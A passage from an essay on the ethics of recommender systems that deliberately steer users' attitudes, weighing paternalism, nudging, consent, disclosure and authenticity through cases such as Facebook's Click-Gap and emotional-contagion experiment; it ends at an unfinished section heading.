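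A personalized sequence of content isn't wrong in itself, since private tutoring provides one too, but other people can check a shared sequence. Thirty students can compare notes about a one-sided reading list, and anyone can look at a rival newspaper's front page. If every viewer gets a different sequence, no one can point to the pattern. A personalized sequence can also adapt each time a viewer refuses something, whereas a newspaper doesn't redesign tomorrow's front page around one reader's reasons for ignoring a famine story.

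The viewer can easily close the app, but this matters less than it seems to. She has no reason to close it if she doesn't know about the path, and leaving would also mean losing the recipes. Most people accept biology lessons even though children can't walk out of them.

The other important difference is accountability. An editor who ran slaughterhouse stories on the front page for a month would have to defend that choice to readers, because they could all see it. At the video service, perhaps a dozen employees know there is a target. If the service announced a month of films about where meat comes from and showed everyone the same ones, it would be acting much like an editor. Whether an announcement alone would be enough is a question about disclosure.

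### When steering is paternalistic

A designer who steers people for their own good may also be acting paternalistically. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically toward another if the act:

1. interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. is done without the other's consent; and
3. is done only because the first person believes it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote her good.

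Steering users along an undisclosed path easily meets the second condition for paternalism, acting without the person's consent. Dworkin notes that this includes cases where someone neither consents nor refuses because she is unaware of what is happening.

The third condition excludes a lot of steering. A service that promotes the documentary for the sake of lambs, or because a meat-substitute company paid for it, may be doing wrong, but it isn't being paternalistic. It would be paternalistic if it promoted the documentary because it thought the viewer would be happier knowing what she eats, or because it wanted to improve her character, which Dworkin calls moral paternalism.

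He also distinguishes people who would interfere only with the means someone chooses from those who would interfere with her ends. If the viewer wants to know how animals die but keeps putting it off, the service interferes at most with her means. If she has no such wish and the service tries to give her one, it interferes with her ends, which is much harder to defend.

The first condition is the hardest to apply, because the service removes nothing from its catalogue. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, argues that recommenders in general are controlling influences that deprive users of liberty, and that users rarely give informed consent to them. That seems too sweeping. A list of lamb recipes doesn't control someone who asked for lamb recipes, and the field experiments on political feeds found only small average effects on attitudes. Varshney also suggests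 adapting a psychological questionnaire that measures, among other things, how susceptible people are to control. A service could gather better evidence by giving it to steered and unsteered users and comparing the results.

Steering can interfere with someone's choices without removing any options, though. Jesse and Jannach point out that a recommender that filters out some options entirely for a user takes away her freedom to choose them. The re-ranking formula comes close to this if it pushes plain recipes so far down the viewer's feed that she never scrolls to them. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty. Under that definition, a path that sets out to change how the viewer decides would probably count as interference.

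Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish being autonomous from the right to be treated as autonomous. A website that runs a misleading advertising campaign violates that right even if its experienced users see through every trick and remain autonomous. Similarly, a viewer who ignores every video a service steers her toward has lost nothing, but she could still complain that the service didn't treat her as autonomous. So trials that find steering has only small effects can't show that it respects this right.

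### Click-Gap

In April 2019, Facebook began ranking some links lower in its news feed using a measure called Click-Gap, which compares how many clicks a website gets from Facebook with how many it gets from elsewhere. The idea is that sites with fake news often have few readers outside Facebook. Suppose one site gets 900,000 clicks from Facebook and 10,000 from the rest of the web, while a newspaper gets 500,000 and 450,000. The gaps are 890,000 and 50,000, so Facebook would demote links to the first site. The company applied the change to all users, whatever they preferred.

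The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called Facebook's Click-Gap "epistemic paternalism", meaning that Facebook acted regardless of users' wishes and only because it would leave them better informed. They thought it was justified because everyone affected could reasonably endorse it. Donohue (2023) argues in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users* that Click-Gap was not paternalistic and that paternalism is the wrong thing to worry about.

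Donohue argues that Click-Gap doesn't fit the definition because Meta, Facebook's owner, almost certainly had other motives too, such as profit. There is also evidence that Meta adopted the change partly because its research suggested that users wanted it. But Donohue's main complaint is that the definition is a bad guide for companies. An ethics committee might want to recommend Click-Gap but learn that it would be paternalistic. Since paternalism depends on motive, the committee could solve the problem by ceasing to care about users and recommending the same change for profit. That would be absurd, because we should want companies to care more about their users.

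Donohue thinks our real objection is to people making decisions that belong to someone else. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat when it is 16°F (−9°C) outside. If she also insists on a blue coat when a red one would do just as well, she has gone too far, even if she believes blue is good for him. In both cases she acts for his benefit and ignores his wishes, but only the colour of the coat lies within his "sphere of legitimate agency".

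Donohue thinks the news feed belongs partly to Meta, partly to users and partly to society. It affects a huge number of people, users depend on it for things they can't get elsewhere, and their contributions helped make it successful. Donohue concludes that users have no complaint against Click-Gap itself, but do have a general complaint about having too little say over the feed.

#### A reply from Donohue's own premises

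Critics can base their best reply on this last concession. If the feed belongs partly to users, then by changing it for everyone without asking, Meta made a decision that was partly theirs, which is just what Donohue says is wrong with paternalism. Donohue could answer that Meta had also imposed the previous ranking without asking, so the change deserves no special criticism. But this suggests that users have a complaint about both rankings, not that they have none. A general complaint about having no say is also hard to separate from the particular decisions made without users.

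The argument from bad advice is also weaker than it looks. People can avoid breaking promises by never making any, but that doesn't discredit the rule against breaking them. Similarly, a company can avoid paternalism by not caring about its users, but it can also keep caring and always let them reject the change. Donohue mentions this option alongside the callous ones. It isn't absurd, though it may not always be practical.

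Concern for users' good can also make steering more persistent, because a company that believes a film is good for its users has a reason to keep recommending it after they have refused.

Donohue is right that companies may care about their users' well-being and that the key question is who should decide. But "paternalism" is still a useful word for the mistake of treating knowing what is good for someone as permission to decide for her.

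Donohue's defence of Click-Gap doesn't extend easily to the slaughterhouse documentary. Click-Gap demotes suspect links and leaves the rest of the feed to prediction, while the path leads the viewer to a particular film. Donohue doubts that users have a strict right to opt out of Click-Gap, partly because opting out could undermine the effort to stop misinformation from spreading. Opting out of a path planned for the viewer's own benefit wouldn't undermine any such effort. And if a child can decide the colour of a coat, an adult can surely decide what she thinks of the meat industry.

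### Open options and changing wants

Designers may reply that they are only nudging, which leaves every option open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nudging is also "about means not ends", because it helps people get what they already want.

When a nudge doesn't suit people, open options protect them by letting them act on their own preferences. But open options can't protect people from a change in those preferences. Suppose the cooking viewer's interest in a lamb recipe is 8 out of 10 and her interest in the documentary is 3. If the service moves the documentary to the top of her feed, she can scroll past it to the recipe. Now suppose an influence path changes her interest to 5 for the recipe and 7 for the documentary. Every recipe is still in the catalogue, but she no longer wants one enough to look for it. Even if the service restored her original feed, she would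 choose the documentary.

As another safeguard, defenders of nudges ask whether people end up better off by their own standards. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them find what they want. In the second, they have a problem with self-control, and a nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, they would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards. Helping the viewer find a stew recipe would be a case of the first kind, and helping her finally watch a film she has been putting off would be a case of the second. A path that changes what she cares about belongs to the third. She might be equally glad of six weeks that led to the documentary and six weeks that led to a passion for butchery, so the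 service can't use her approval to choose between them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, since people might be happy either way.

Pettigrew (2023) argues in *Nudging for changing selves* that we can't always judge a nudge by whether the person is glad of it afterward. Suppose a government nudges a contented childless man to adopt. He would have refused beforehand, but once the child arrives, he loves it and is glad he was nudged. The nudge still seems illegitimate, because the government led him to a goal he didn't have, knowing that his goals would change to match. A documentary matters much less than a child, but a recommender that steers a viewer toward an attitude raises the same problem. If its recommendations lead her to a documentary that makes her disapprove of animal slaughter, she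 will probably also be glad that she followed them.

The defence of nudges is weak even when they aren't meant to change preferences. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that it appeals to people's own "purified" preferences, while behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options. If a viewer has no settled view about slaughterhouse films, the service can't claim to be helping her get what she already wants, even though it has no preference of hers to override.

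Arguing that some influence is unavoidable isn't enough to defend nudges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Jones had to bump into some people, but that doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

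The defence that steering is only a nudge, because users can still choose other content, gets weaker as steering gets better at changing what people want. There is little evidence so far that a few months of altered recommendations have lasting effects on those wants, so a service that only reorders its feed may still be nudging in the ordinary sense. But when a designer sets out to change viewers' attitudes, the freedom to choose other content protects them mainly if the attempt fails.

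## Consent and disclosure

A service that wants to change what people care about could ask them first. If the cooking viewer agrees to six weeks of videos leading to the slaughterhouse documentary, the steering is no longer secret or paternalistic. But how far her consent justifies the steering depends on exactly what she agreed to and whether she understood it.

### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees voluntarily and can change her mind later. Researchers who experiment on people have worked under such conditions for decades. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) quotes a minimum version from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, in which researchers must describe the study and its foreseeable risks, name someone who will answer questions, and let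 people leave without penalty.

The video service would have to tell the viewer anything likely to change her answer, including the target, the length of the campaign and the fact that some films show animals dying. It would also have to make sure she understood this, and a clause on the fourteenth page of a contract wouldn't be enough. Whether she agrees voluntarily depends on what she would lose by refusing. Varshney notes that online services often give people a "take it or leave it" choice. If refusing means losing the recipes, her agreement may show only that she wants the recipes.

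The right to withdraw is hard to honour fully. If she stops the campaign after three weeks, the service can drop the target from its formula, but its model of her will still contain three weeks of clicks on farm videos. People's recommendations still differed two months after the Chinese bedtime campaign, so the service would have to delete those clicks as well, though this wouldn't undo any change in what she thinks about lamb.

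Puschmann and Bozdag report the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's argument that people cannot sensibly consent to hazards nobody knows about. This problem applies to steering because a service doesn't know how months of it affect people's attitudes. To protect the purpose of consent, van de Poel says the service should tell people that they are in an experiment and what the known risks are, let them stop, and tell them when the experiment ends.

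### Four things a user might agree to

| What she agrees to | What she then knows | What this could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Software uses her data to personalise and improve the service | Ordinary ranking |
| Steering in general | The service sometimes promotes videos for reasons other than her tastes | A mild preference between videos that suit her about equally |
| A named target | The service wants to lead her to films about how farm animals die | The influence path, though she doesn't know each step |
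| Each step | The service wants to show her this particular video | Showing her that video |

Terms of service don't give users the information that consent requires, and users usually don't understand what they are agreeing to. The cooking viewer accepted hers to learn how to braise lamb. Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) compares such terms with the Common Rule, the US regulations for research on people, which require a description of the research's purpose, duration, risks and benefits. It concludes that clicking "Agree" to blanket terms falls far short of that standard.

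Asking a user to agree to steering in general is more honest, but the agreement is too broad. It would cover steering her toward a slaughterhouse documentary, a film against abortion, or whatever the highest bidder wants to sell. She might welcome one of these and hate the others.

The most suitable form of consent for an influence path is agreement to a named target. People who sign up for a course don't approve every lecture, and a user needn't approve every video if she knows where the videos lead. But the service has to name the right kind of target, whether a topic or an attitude, because someone could happily accept "We'd like to show you films about meat production" and refuse "We hope you will come to disapprove of industrial slaughter."

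Asking for consent at each step can be the weakest option, although it looks the most careful. A viewer could agree one at a time to videos about lamb stew, a farm, a shepherd and an abattoir visit without ever learning about the plan that connects them. She would also soon start tapping "yes" without reading. Declining a video doesn't always prevent its influence, because she has still seen its title and picture. Jesse and Jannach describe experiments in which highlighting one product as a recommendation didn't make people choose it more often, but recommending a particularly large backpack led them to choose larger backpacks on average.

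So the service should ask the user about the target, tell her what kind of change it aims for, and put a stop button beside every video on the path. Her consent is still a difficulty, because the steering is going to change her wishes.

### People who would refuse, and children

Some viewers would refuse this help if asked. A designer may believe that these viewers are avoiding content they would be glad to have seen, and may be right about some of them. But the argument from temptation only justifies helping viewers do what they already want to do. If a viewer understands the question, her refusal is the best available evidence that she doesn't want the help.

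Instead of asking a viewer whether she consents to being steered, the service might predict her answer from those of similar users. Recommenders are good at this sort of prediction, but predicting that she would agree isn't the same as getting her consent. If the model were right about 90% of a million viewers, it would be wrong about 100,000, and they would have no way of finding out.

Children can meet some of the conditions for consent but not others. A nine-year-old who likes baking videos can say that she doesn't want to watch a lamb die, and the service should take that as final. She can't weigh a six-week plan to change her attitude to meat. US research rules generally require a parent's permission and, when the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The same arrangement would suit a recommender, provided the parent agrees to the named target. A father who accepted the terms of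 service for a family account three years ago hasn't given that permission.

Schools shape children's values without asking each parent about each lesson, but parents can read the syllabus. If a service can't tell which family member is watching, it has no good way to get permission and should not use such targets on shared accounts.

### The emotional-contagion study

The best-known dispute about changing feeds without specific consent concerns a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between friends online. The journal PNAS published the results in June 2014, and a public outcry followed. In July the journal's editor-in-chief attached a formal warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), to the paper.

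Adam Kramer of Facebook ran the experiment and wrote it up with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then both at Cornell University. Software counted a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Each time people in one group opened their feeds, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. People in a second group lost negative posts in the same way. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random.

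The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote themselves:

| Compared with the control group | Positive posts withheld | Negative posts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words, as a share of all words | −0.1 percentage points | +0.06 points |
| Negative words, as a share of all words | +0.04 points | −0.07 points |
| Total words written | −3.3% | −0.3% |

People who posted during the week wrote about 200 words each on average, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people. With so many participants, even this tiny difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that people wrote slightly differently, but it's weaker evidence that they felt differently. The word-counting method came from clinical research, and its developers first tested it on diaries and similar writing, not short status updates.

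Kramer and his colleagues wrote that their study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they join, and that this acceptance constituted informed consent. The policy in force in January 2012 apparently didn't mention research.

#### For the experiment

Defenders pointed out that Facebook always filters the feed. According to Puschmann and Bozdag, it was then choosing about 300 items from an average of 1,500, and users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages. No researcher read anyone's messages. The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) reported Kramer's explanation that the company wanted to check a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel negative or left out. It seems good that Facebook wanted to know this.

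Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) argues that the critics inappropriately applied the rules of medical research, and compares Facebook users with shoppers who give up some privacy in return for the benefits of a supermarket loyalty card.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defends companies that experiment on their users. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion", the mistake of being more suspicious of randomly assigning people to A or B than of imposing A on everyone without testing it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she adds that launching Facebook was itself a radical change with unknown effects on mental health, and nobody demanded a federal investigation of that.

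#### Against it

Critics of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment mainly complained that participants had agreed only to the standard terms and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Cornell's review board had decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Verma accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that people had no proper chance to consent or opt out. A press article, *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, called the study "almost certainly legal", which may be right but doesn't settle whether it was acceptable.

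The defence that Facebook always filters the feed assumes that users know it does. Research that Puschmann and Bozdag cite found that most users didn't know precisely how the filtering worked, and some didn't know about it at all. People who don't know that posts are missing won't look for them. The national-security lawyer Mary DeRosa thought that some users would have agreed to such research if asked, but that "it is unlikely that a single one actually did".

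The study also had no special protection for people at risk. The only entry requirement the paper lists is viewing Facebook in English, so the sample presumably included teenagers and people with depression. The average effect was tiny, but a few people could still have been strongly affected, and the researchers had no way to notice if someone was doing badly.

Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, read public comments on news articles about Facebook's emotional contagion study and found fundamental disagreement about what Facebook is, which helps explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. People who see Facebook as a magazine expect it to leave things out, while those who see it as more like a postal service for friends would consider that hiding people's letters.

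#### Whether the A/B illusion excuses steering

Psychologists disagree about how common Meyer's illusion is. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (*Experimentation Aversion*, 2019) found a statistical problem in the study that reported it. They tested seven of the original nine scenarios, and the effect disappeared in all seven when they corrected the problem. On their account, people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer replied with five new studies (abstract in *Is randomization repugnant?*, 2020) and maintained that people often object to experiments even when they approve of both policies.

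This dispute matters less for steering than it seems to. Meyer is right that a trial is no worse than imposing one of its conditions on everyone. But this defends a trial only if the service could acceptably impose each condition without asking. If secretly steering all viewers to the documentary would be wrong, secretly steering a random half of them is wrong for the same reason. People who objected to Facebook's experiment but not to its everyday ranking may have been inconsistent, but they could resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both.

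### Three levels of disclosure

Even without asking for consent, a service can tell people what it is doing. It can disclose that steering occurs, what the target is, or why it is showing this item now. The cooking viewer might see these three notices:

1. "We sometimes promote videos for reasons other than your interests."
2. "This spring we are leading viewers toward films about how farm animals are killed."
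3. "We picked this farm visit because it leads toward those films. Going by your viewing alone, you would have seen a lamb recipe."

The first notice gives her almost nothing to act on, because she can't tell which videos it applies to. The second lets her decide whether she objects. She sees the third when she is choosing what to watch, which matters because few people remember a notice they read four weeks earlier.

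A third-level notice can mislead if the second-level one is missing. Platforms already attach "why you see this" notes to some items, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, found that these give only broad categories. They built a mock-up of TikTok in which each video has a coloured icon showing which kind of data contributed most to the choice, such as the user's clicks or her age and location, and roughly how much it contributed. In interviews, 19 people said that features like this helped them understand the feed. But the icon doesn't show what the designer wanted. The shepherd's video would get the colour for "interaction patterns", because the viewer did click on a lamb stew, and she would learn nothing about the documentary.

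*Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (Schelenz, Segal and Gal, 2020) comes closer to the disclosure that steering requires. Its nine recommended practices include telling users the designer's goals and how the system may affect them, in terms each user can understand and act on.

Some systems can easily generate an accurate third-level notice. In the earlier example, the 2024 re-ranking formula put the abattoir film above a lamb recipe. The service can rerun the ranking without the term for progress toward the target, find that the recipe would have come first, and label only the videos whose position the target changed. The choices of a planner based on a language model would be harder to explain accurately, since the reasons it writes down may not be what produced them.

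### The publicity test

Being willing to tell people they are being steered is a weaker requirement than telling them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudges famous, borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls: governments shouldn't adopt any policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to their citizens. Under this principle, the designer of a recommender should steer users only if she would openly defend to them what she steers them toward and how.

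The test catches many problematic practices. A service would probably not want to announce that it took money from a meat-substitute company to change viewers' tastes, or that it pushed harder on viewers it had rated as impressionable. Designers can also apply the test before they build anything, when the plan is still easy to change.

But a sincere designer can pass the test without telling anyone. She may be ready to defend the documentary campaign on television, but if no journalist asks, her viewers never hear of it. The test also has to require a defence to the cooking viewers, including those who would be furious, because defending the campaign to an animal charity would be easy. Even if she could defend the policy well to those viewers, she still wouldn't have permission from each person it affects.

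The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that people should be able to "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so", and several ethicists have since proposed that an attentive, knowledgeable observer should be able to spot each nudge. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes this standard as a middle position between what a policy's designer has announced and what people actually notice. It works for a supermarket shelf, which anyone can inspect, but works badly for a steered sequence of recommendations, because each viewer sees only her own feed. Personalised steering can meet the standard only if the service publishes its targets.

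### Nudges that people know about

Bovens also suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, designers would have to choose between disclosing a nudge and getting its full effect. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly by adding a message that tells people about the nudge.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people followed a hidden nudge, an effect of that size would mean about 55% followed a disclosed one. Disclosure had no clear effect on intentions or on what people thought of the nudge.

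I wouldn't conclude that disclosure helps. In the studies that included a group with no nudge, Bruns and colleagues found no significant difference between disclosed and hidden nudges. Two corrections for unpublished results move the estimate slightly below zero, while a third raises it to 0.40. Some of the messages also did more than disclose the nudge. One effectively asked for help by telling participants that going along with the nudge would guarantee that the researchers could accomplish their objectives.

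The evidence that disclosure does little harm is better, though it comes mainly from one kind of nudge. About 88% of the results concern defaults, where people get an option unless they choose another. Individual experiments give an idea of the range:

- People who had earned a 50-cent bonus could give part of it to charity, and the default was to give. Disclosure cut the share who gave from 62% to 50%, a rare case of clear harm.
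- In an experiment with higher stakes, the default was to give away €8 of a €10 fee. Disclosure made no significant difference.
- In two field experiments on food choices, the combined effect of disclosure was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12.
- An experiment with 1,219 people in the UK listed products in order of their carbon footprint. Telling people about the order made no significant difference. This is the closest of these nudges to a recommender.

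Michaelsen points out that disclosure might change so little because people don't take it in. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a multiple-choice question about what the message had told them. People also sometimes notice nudges that aren't disclosed, as 71% of students did with a default in one experiment. Many studies may therefore have compared two groups that knew roughly the same amount about the nudge.

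The content of a disclosure might also matter. In a review of 87 tests described by the University of Pennsylvania, transparency made nudges work better in 38% of cases and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the only kind of disclosure with a clear benefit.

These experiments mostly involved a single small choice that participants had little reason to resist. Michaelsen suspects the result depends on whether the nudge fits people's values. A meat eater who learns that a service's recommendations are meant to change how she feels about meat has much more reason to resist than someone who learns that a box on a survey was pre-ticked.

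#### Evidence from recommenders

Experiments on recommenders provide only indirect evidence about disclosure. In *Nudging towards exposure diversity* (2022), 337 people used a virtual news site with one of four recommenders, three of which promoted more varied news. People using those three did read more varied news, but didn't think they had. If people can't tell that a recommender is steering them, a notice would give them information they would otherwise miss.

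Messages written to persuade have done poorly. *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* (Forstner, Starke and Trattner, 2026) reports two experiments, with 150 and 200 Americans, who chose between an article from their favourite news category and one from their least favourite. Many saw a message beside the second article, for example that fact-checkers had verified it or that 82% of readers of their age and region recommended it. The messages didn't significantly increase the number of people who chose that article. None of them revealed that anyone was trying to lead readers to it, so the experiments don't test disclosure. They do suggest that a persuasive message won't make up for any readers lost by disclosing the steering.

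### Targets that only secrecy can reach

Suppose the service asks 1,000 viewers to consent to the documentary campaign, and 300 agree, 300 refuse and 400 don't answer. Steering all 1,000 secretly instead would add only the 700 who would have refused or not answered. So a designer who insists on secrecy is arguing for steering people who haven't agreed, many of whom would refuse if asked.

The reason openness would defeat the aim still matters. Some viewers would refuse because they don't want to change how they feel about meat, and secrecy overrides that choice. Others don't object to the film but dislike being pushed. They might accept if they could set the pace themselves, so a designer should try that before concluding that only secrecy works.

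In a few cases surprise is useful, and people can consent in advance to not being told. A course on spotting one-sided documentaries might show one without warning to see whether students notice. The students can agree beforehand to unannounced tests, and the teacher can explain each one afterwards. A cooking service could offer something similar to viewers who want their habits challenged without knowing when.

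Designers may say that a user's refusal shouldn't settle the matter when steering would prevent harm to animals or other people. We do sometimes restrict people without their agreement to protect others, but normally through rules they can read, criticise and try to change. So the argument, if it works, supports steering people openly without their consent, but not hiding what they are being steered toward.

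### Trials that keep people in the dark

Researchers have a better excuse for withholding information, since people who know that their feed is meant to make them less hostile may give less hostile answers whether or not it worked. Grimmelmann rejects this kind of reason as grounds for not asking for consent at all, because if it could outweigh informed consent, "informed consent would never be viable".

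Researchers can ask for consent without spoiling the result, as medical trials do. Patients learn which treatments the trial includes and agree not to know which one they are getting. Researchers running a feed experiment could likewise describe every ranker, and the possibility of an unchanged feed, to everyone who joins. The control group would have the same expectations as the others, so the comparison would stay fair. Some people who dislike the aims would drop out, making the results less informative about people like them. That loss seems acceptable when the aim is to change someone's attitudes.

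Another option is to tell people afterwards. Hancock, who co-wrote the Facebook study, later proposed this because he thought asking in advance was unrealistic when online experiments are so common. Another commentator suggested that Facebook could have emailed participants the happy and sad posts they had missed. This remedy suits a week of missing posts better than six months of steering, because an email can't undo a change in attitude. Telling people afterwards may also lose the researchers some goodwill. Michaelsen cites experiments in which people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they found out later, but usually not when they were told beforehand.

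Ethics boards don't always ask whether people have agreed to be influenced. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* describes a six-country experiment with advertisements encouraging people to get vaccinated against Covid-19. The researchers didn't seek consent, and their university's board approved this because Meta gave the researchers only totals, not data on individuals. That protects people's privacy, but it doesn't mean they had agreed to let someone try to change their behaviour. Advertisements at least look like attempts to persuade, unlike a reordered feed.

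Blind trials only measure how steering affects people who don't know its target, but a service that respected its users would tell them. The 1.5-degree drop in polarization might be smaller if people knew what the ranker was for, or larger if they had chosen it and wanted it to work.

The video service could use four groups of consenting viewers to test whether a notice weakens the steering. Two groups would get the influence path and two the ordinary feed, and one group in each pair would also see a notice naming the target. Comparing the two groups with the ordinary feed would measure the effect of the notice by itself, which most nudge studies can't separate from the effect of the nudge. If 20% of the viewers steered without a notice watched the documentary, the service would need about 900 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a fall to 15% among those steered with one.

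## Reflective endorsement when preferences change

When the cooking viewer agrees to six weeks of videos about farm animals, she bases her decision on desires that the service is trying to change. When she judges the campaign afterwards, she relies on the disapproval of slaughter that it gave her. Frankfurt's test is whether she endorses a desire on reflection, which helps only if we know whether to use her judgment from before or after the campaign.

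### Wanting to want something

In the 1971 account behind this test, Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire to watch a comedy, from second-order desires, which are about first-order ones. He paid special attention to second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts could have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if she wanted to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand her patients, but never wanted the craving to make her take it.

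Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each spend the evening watching kitchen disasters. Ana is annoyed with herself and wishes she wanted to watch the slaughterhouse documentary instead. Ben has thought about his taste for disasters and is happy with it. Carl has never considered the matter. They correspond to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, his willing addict and his "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which desire that is.

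A ranker that learns from clicks will treat all three alike. On Frankfurt's view, only Ana is acting against her own will, so a service that led her to the documentary would be helping her, much as in the temptation model. The same steering would override Ben. Carl has no view about his own desires that the service could respect, but asking him could prompt him to form one. Asking isn't foolproof because, according to the course notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, Frankfurt allowed that people can want something without knowing it.

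Ana's wish may not be truly hers either. Perhaps she wants to want documentaries only because she is anxious to impress new friends, and she dislikes that anxiety. Her second-order desire is then as alien to her as her taste for kitchen disasters, and a third-order desire could have the same problem. Frankfurt later relied on wholehearted identification, meaning that a person endorses some of her desires without being divided about them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that their emphasis had moved from whether a person owns her desires, as a condition for judging her morally, to an ideal of psychic health.

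Wholeheartedness stops the regress, but successful steering can also produce wholeheartedness. If the influence path works well enough, the cooking viewer will disapprove of slaughter, approve of her disapproval and feel no conflict. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because those desires may also come from indoctrination.

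### How the desire came about

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, added a historical condition. A person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that move her and the process by which she comes to identify with them also meets certain standards. A later version, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*, rules out influences that "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual". *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's approach structural and Dworkin's procedural. A purely structural account cannot distinguish a viewer who came to disapprove of slaughter through an influence path from one who did so through her own reading.

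A service could apply Dworkin's demand after the six weeks by showing the viewer the full record, including the target, the reason for each video and what she would have seen otherwise. She might say that she would never have looked into the subject alone and doesn't mind having been steered to it. Or she might still disapprove of slaughter but feel used. In that case she endorses the desire but rejects the process, so the steering fails Dworkin's standard. A service that hides its influence can't claim that she accepts the process, because she doesn't know what it was.

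But she examines the record with a mind that the campaign helped to form, and people whose views have been changed tend to forgive whoever changed them. Vice argues that someone can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. Hyun requires that a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation, whatever she now thinks of that history. Under this requirement, her approval doesn't make her autonomous if she was manipulated, but someone else then has to decide which histories count as manipulation. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that theories of this kind struggle to find a non-arbitrary way to separate the causes that defeat autonomy from the ordinary causes of behaviour.

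### Feeds that tell people who they are

Brown says someone who acts on the desires she endorses has "volitional alignment". He adds self-understanding as another part of authenticity, since people can endorse desires because they are mistaken about themselves.

His example is Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family. She notices that her feed contains a lot of content for conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and reduces contact with her relatives to resist this tendency. But the recommender may have chosen the content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Farah is acting on a clear second-order desire, but she may not have the tendency she is trying to resist.

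Deliberate steering could easily cause the same mistake. When farm films appear, the cooking viewer may assume that the service has detected an interest in animals. She may think, "I suppose I must care about this," and come to endorse a desire that she believes she already had. Her endorsement would then depend on a false belief about why the films were recommended. Brown proposes that recommenders explain their choices, and here the explanation would have to include the target toward which the service is steering her.

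Brown also sees a tension between control and self-discovery. Users who choose everything they see may never come across an unexpected suggestion that makes them question themselves, as one did for the journalist Ellie House. He suggests asking users questions that reveal patterns the system has detected, such as whether they want more of the content that people with similar habits enjoy, so that they learn something but still make the decision.

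Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a slower effect on identity. A recommender assigns someone to a category, shows her what fits it and treats her response as confirmation. Over time she may come to see herself as a fan of a genre that mattered little to her before, and this self-image then influences which desires she endorses. They don't think this is always bad. People are poor at introspection and often invent explanations for what they do, so a recommender's picture of someone may sometimes be more accurate than her own. They worry most when the change serves a third party.

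Endorsement is different from responsiveness to reasons, which some philosophers consider the core of autonomy. After six weeks, one viewer may wholeheartedly endorse her new disapproval of slaughter but refuse to consider any evidence that some farms treat animals well. Another may admit that the evidence persuaded her but not endorse the change, because she can't enjoy lamb anymore and wishes she could. Bonicalzi and colleagues treat both capacities as parts of autonomy. To respect both, a service would ask viewers whether they approved of the change, and then show them the best film on the other side to see whether they could still reconsider.

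### One change and three tests

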